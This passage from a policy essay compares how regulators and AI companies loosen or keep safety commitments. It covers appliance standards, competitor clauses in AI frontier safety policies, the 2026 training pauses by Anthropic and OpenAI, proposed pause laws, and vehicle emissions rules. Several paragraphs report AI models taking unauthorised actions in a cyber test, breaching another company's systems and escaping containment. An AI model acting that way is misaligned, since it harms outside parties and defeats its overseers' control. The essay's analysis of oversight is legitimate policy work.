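A regulator who foresees this may also start with a lower standard. Suppose a strict standard has an 80% chance of being cheap to meet, with a net benefit of $100 million a year, and a 20% chance of being expensive, with a net loss of $150 million a year. The strict standard's expected net benefit is $50 million a year. A moderate standard has a net benefit of $40 million a year in either case. After six years the regulator learns the true cost and can revise the standard for the remaining four years.

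| Starting standard | Expected benefit over ten years, if it can fall | If it can't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $652 million | $500 million |
| Moderate | $592 million | $592 million |

The regulator should start with a strict standard if it can loosen it later, and with a moderate one if a floor prevents that. Starting with the moderate standard costs $60 million in this example, or 9% of the benefit. The loss would be smaller if the regulator learned the real cost sooner. But the calculation assumes that the regulator would loosen the standard only if it proved expensive. DOE postponed its air-conditioner standard 11 days after publishing it, almost five years before anyone had to comply, so it can't have learned much about the real cost.

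There is little evidence that regulators behave this way. *Antibacksliding*, an article on the Clean Water Act, advises permit holders to examine the limits they agree to very carefully, which suggests that companies bargain harder when a limit is hard to undo. DOE's history suggests the opposite. It chose no standards in 1983, before the floor existed, and chose a standard of 13 over its own proposal of 12 in 2001, when the floor was in force. The law also requires DOE to aim for the greatest improvement that is feasible and economically justified, which limits how low it can start. Legal Planet adds that manufacturers have more reason to look for cheaper ways to comply if they can't lobby for a lower standard.

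Several designs limit the harm from a mistake without removing the floor. DOE allowed 45 days for reporting errors, so it could correct a mistake before publication made the standard permanent. Another design grants exceptions to individual companies. In 2004 DOE let two makers of air conditioners for unusually narrow ducts sell units rated 11, while all other makers still had to reach 13. Congress later wrote a lower standard for such systems into law.

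The Clean Water Act's listed exceptions go further, because they allow for new facts and for some of the regulator's own errors. A requirement of equivalent protection, like the AI Act's clauses on the overall level of protection, is more flexible still. But it leaves more to argue about, because two measures that protect people in different ways are much harder to compare than ratings of 12 and 13.

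Under a higher burden of proof, a regulator would need stronger evidence to loosen a standard than to set it. H.R. 4626, which the House of Representatives passed in February 2026, mostly does the opposite. It would let DOE revoke a standard after a petition and a four-part test, and it would set minimum energy savings for any new one. DOE would also have to review each new standard within two years and revoke it if it wasn't feasible or economically justified. Manufacturers usually have three or five years to comply, so DOE would have to do this review before the standard took effect.

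## Can a commitment survive when rivals do not share it?

A legal minimum safety standard applies to every manufacturer in a market, so none of them loses customers to a less careful rival by obeying it. But if a company makes a safety promise on its own and keeping it takes six months, its customers can buy from a competitor that made no such promise.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February 2026 mainly because rivals might not share its commitments. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared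 Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued at the time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on at full speed.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach levels at which the old policy required security against state-backed hackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, saw no way to build such security in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He thought neither was a good idea for Anthropic. The old policy seemed to require one or the other, which explains why, by his account, staff were under pressure to find that models fell short of a threshold.

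He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. In the politics of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He thinks some firms close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't see the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer that all hold back.

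This reasoning is more convincing about a pause of several years than about one of several weeks. It also depends on the company that continues to compete remaining more careful than the others. If it releases models as quickly as careless rivals do, it gives up some of the caution that was its reason for competing.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. When he and METR developed the idea in 2023, METR suggested an escape clause for cases where careless developers rushed ahead. But some of Anthropic's staff described its policy as much stricter. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered a complaint that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger said they were "very clear" and quoted the policy's commitment to pause whenever the company's ability to build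 larger models outstripped its safety procedures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them.

Hubinger later said he had meant that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, but that right makes "commits to pausing" much weaker than most readers would assume. Karnofsky accepts that some people probably made career decisions based on the promise, though he has seen few specific examples.

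Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, but that it should still lose some trust. Anthropic may need that trust later, because a joint pause would require companies to believe each other's promises.

GovAI's researchers argued that an actual pause would be a credible signal of danger because it costs the company so much. Karnofsky agrees that this could be true in some circumstances and has a private document describing when he thinks a lone pause would be right. He didn't turn it into a commitment because he doubted he could define those circumstances well enough to bind the company. That is a fair worry about an open-ended pause, but Anthropic could have promised something smaller, such as a 30-day halt after crossing a threshold. This would have cost far less than a pause of several years and given outsiders time to react.

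### Competitor clauses at three companies

A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards, or requires it to raise them, depending on what rivals do. The table compares Anthropic's old footnote and the three clauses in Appendix A of its current policy with the competitor clauses in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Clause | Condition | What the company may or must do |
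|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, old footnote | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk | May lower its safeguards; would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, Appendix A: in the lead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
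| Anthropic, Appendix A: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case | Must match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, Appendix A: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
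| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards if it says so publicly and judges that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk; must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Other companies don't adopt similar protocols | Its own adoption "may depend" on theirs |

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, whereas the old footnote covered only responses to a rival. The clauses in Appendix A can only add duties, but their conditions are hard to meet. The duty to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about every rival, so one careless or secretive rival is enough to remove it. The duty that applies when Anthropic leads requires delay, which shortens the lead and can therefore end the duty. Karnofsky himself describes this part of the policy as a signal of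 intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest safeguards against quiet weakening, because the company must announce the adjustment and stay stricter than the rival that prompted it. Google DeepMind's is the loosest, since it neither requires an announcement nor specifies how many companies have to hold back.

Several of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk one company's system adds to what others already pose. Suppose three companies sell equally dangerous models to the same criminals. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change little, because the criminals would use one of the other two. But if all three withdrew, the danger would disappear. Anthropic therefore promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is relatively small.

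### One cut among three companies

Suppose companies A, B and C each test a new model for ten weeks before release. C runs short of money and cuts its testing to six weeks. The table shows how many weeks each company tests under two rules.

| Event | Each may match its weakest rival | Each must match its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| C cuts to six weeks | A and B follow: 6, 6, 6 | C must go back: 10, 10, 10 |
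| C can afford ten weeks again | Nobody has to move: 6, 6, 6 | No change: 10, 10, 10 |
| A finds a useful test that takes two more weeks | Only A adds it: 8, 6, 6 | All add it: 12, 12, 12 |

Under the first rule, C's temporary trouble lowers testing permanently. By the time C recovers, its rivals have cut their testing too, and each company can justify six weeks by pointing to the other two. A can add the new test, but it can also drop it at any time. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would limit the damage slightly, because if A and B followed it, they could not cut testing below seven weeks, counting in whole weeks.

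The second rule reverses the incentives. C gains no lasting advantage from its cut, and A can add a test without falling behind because its rivals have to add it too. But a large company could use this rule to burden smaller ones with expensive tests of little value. Anthropic's clause about better safeguards avoids this problem because it covers only measures Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost.

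The second rule also works only on companies that have accepted it. If C never accepted it, A and B keep testing for ten weeks while C releases its models a month earlier. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals wouldn't apply, because C isn't careful. So the clause is weakest in the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

### Who slowed down in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their own work several times within months of Anthropic's rewrite. The work involved pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

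| When | What the company did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI slowed work on its model Astra and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | A prior threshold and an incident |
| Summer, disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Incidents |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | An incident |
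| 28 September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretion |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Discretion |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Discretion |

OpenAI's August slowdown is the only one in which a preset threshold clearly played a part. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was slowing Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and an incident in which its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test.

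OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. The threshold led to extra testing and safeguards and then to a release, which is roughly how such a framework should work. But because the breach happened at almost the same time, nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

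Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links OpenAI's September pause to another incident on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI set this condition after the incident and judged for itself when it had met it. The following week, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems.

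No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, and apparently no threshold did either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that the company acted "proactively" because it wanted better alignment and security than it had. Anthropic had declared its AI research threshold met on 10 November, but crossing it requires a delay only under the conditions in Appendix A. Amodei also wrote that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic probably did not think it had a clear lead. Since April, its policy has mentioned that it may pause in other cases too, so the delay was consistent with the policy but not required by it.

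The delay may matter less than it sounds. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They think the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the effect. They expect a larger effect from the 14-day wait, estimating that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These medians come from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that the length of an announced delay is a poor guide to how much a company has slowed down.

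### How much did rivals matter?

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition prevents a leading company from stopping even briefly. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other. More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the first pauses as a direct result of it.

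She also notes that the two companies seemed to be competing to show that they cared more about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition can therefore raise standards as well as lower them, at least when a series of alarming incidents has drawn the attention of customers, staff and investors.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates mention whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that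 Anthropic encourages other companies to build advanced AI faster by trying to lead the field so that they will copy it. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who noticed the missing fine-tuning test, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that slows down at its own discretion can speed up again whenever it chooses, and its rivals can't plan around a pause without knowing what would start or end it.

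In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether a six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing, is long or costly enough to count.

### Proposals to bind everyone

If the main obstacle to caution is that rivals won't share it, companies should want a law that applies to all of them. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with a report from OpenAI, which argued that "democratic governments", not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules. By September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*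 (Siddiqui, 2026). Such an agreement might be hard to reach.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes the most rigorous form, a full safety case, as something to work towards.

Amodei proposed a fuller set of rules in November:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
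- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period resembles the duty to match the strongest company in the example above, because everyone would lose the same number of weeks. Lifland supports it but would make it longer. He and his colleagues disagree with Amodei's view that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, since an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers.

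Anthropic had already made a weaker proposal in private. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The breach of Hugging Face, which was serious enough for OpenAI to pause some of its training, would probably not have met the bill's conditions for blocking a model.

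Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, called Anthropic's version weaker because it made models much harder to block and set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The court hearing has some merit because it would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it is hard to prove that a danger is imminent while a model is still in training.

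The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had accepted this only alongside an equally strong federal law. After the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A draft bill isn't a commitment, so Anthropic broke no promise, but outsiders could compare its public and private positions only because someone leaked the text.

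### The California effect

Carmakers have faced the same problem for decades, and California's market has sometimes solved it. Since 1967 federal law has let the state set its own vehicle emissions standards if it gets a federal waiver. Other states may copy California's standards but can't write their own. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect", in which strict rules in a large, rich market can raise standards elsewhere.

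The effect depends on the cost of making two versions of a product. Suppose a cleaner engine adds $100 to the cost of a car, and a separate production line for California costs $150 million a year. A company that sells a million cars a year in other states would sell the clean version everywhere, because fitting the cleaner engine to those cars too would cost only $100 million. If it sold three million there, that would cost $300 million, so it would build two versions. Once a company has paid to meet the stricter standard, it has a reason to want its rivals to face the same cost. Vogel found this in Europe in the 1980s, when German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, had less to fear from strict European rules than their French and Italian competitors.

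A government with a large market can require safeguards on any AI model sold there, and developers may find it simpler to use the same safeguards everywhere. But control over market access gives the government little influence over models that companies use for their own research and don't sell.

California also showed that some companies will keep to a stricter standard than their rivals. In July 2019, while the federal government was preparing to relax its vehicle standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with the state to cut their new cars' emissions by about 3.7% a year nationwide. The final federal rule required about 1.5% a year. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler did not join, and supported the federal government in court when it tried to end California's power to set such standards. The four companies still signed binding contracts with the state in 2020. They may have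 expected a later administration to tighten the national rules, as one did in 2021.

Joint promises of this kind carry a legal risk. Two months after the announcement, the Justice Department began investigating whether the four carmakers had broken competition law by agreeing on emissions. It closed the case in February 2020 without taking action. AI companies that agreed to pause together could face the same question, which helps explain why Anthropic has asked for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

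### Congress cancels the waivers

California's influence lasts only as long as the federal government lets the state set its own standards. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions that cancelled federal waivers that had allowed California's standards. One waiver covered a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and the others covered two truck rules. Eleven other states had adopted the car rule.

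Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel recent federal rules by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes an ordinary bill usually needs. The Senate passed the resolution on cars by 51 to 44, even though the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the waivers weren't rules and that the act didn't cover them. Restoring the waivers would probably take a new law, as with the appliance standards that Congress cancelled this way.

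California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, arguing that Congress had used a procedure that didn't apply and had interfered with the states' powers. The suit faced a difficult obstacle because the act restricts judges from reviewing what Congress does under it. The weakening was open, since the resolutions named the waivers and members voted on them in public.

In 2023 the largest American truckmakers agreed to meet California's truck standards even if someone successfully challenged the state's authority to set them. In return, the state relaxed some requirements and gave them more time. In August 2025 Daimler Truck, Volvo, Paccar and International sued to get out of the agreement, complaining that California expected them to comply while the Justice Department was telling them to stop. The promise broke down once keeping it meant defying the federal government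 as well as bearing a cost.

### Europe's car targets

The EU has also relaxed targets that its carmakers were struggling to meet. A 2019 law required each company to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars to 15% below their 2021 level from 2025. A company that missed its target would pay €95 per car sold for every gram per kilometre over the limit. Manufacturers warned in early 2025 that the fines could reach billions of euros at a time of weak demand for electric cars and growing Chinese competition.

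In April 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies average their results over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of meeting the target each year. Parliament approved the change in May by 458 votes to 101, and the Council approved it the same month. Under the old rule, a company that sells a million cars a year and exceeds its target by 5 grams in both 2025 and 2026 would have owed €475 million for each of those years. Now it owes nothing if it beats the target by 10 grams in 2027.

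The target didn't change, and a company that misses it at first has to catch up later. But if the company would have beaten the 2027 target by 10 grams per kilometre anyway, the new rule lets it use that surplus to offset two years of excess emissions. Its cars would then emit about 3.3 grams per kilometre more, on average over the three years, than if it had also met the target in the first two years. Volvo Cars, which had prepared for the 2025 deadline, objected to the late change, which made its investment worth less by giving its rivals more time.

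On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger relaxation. A 2023 law requires new cars to emit no carbon dioxide at the exhaust from 2035, a cut of 100% from the 2021 level. The Commission would lower the required cut to 90%, so that carmakers could keep selling some plug-in hybrids and other cars with combustion engines. Carmakers would have to offset the remaining 10% with credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU and for cleaner fuels.

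Like the delay to the AI Act, this change needs an amending law that both Parliament and the Council accept. In both proposals the Commission weakens the rules openly, publishing the figures and giving the industry's competitive position as one of its reasons. The credits make the second proposal harder to judge, because a company might have bought the cleaner steel anyway, and the credit would then allow more exhaust emissions without any new reduction elsewhere to offset them.
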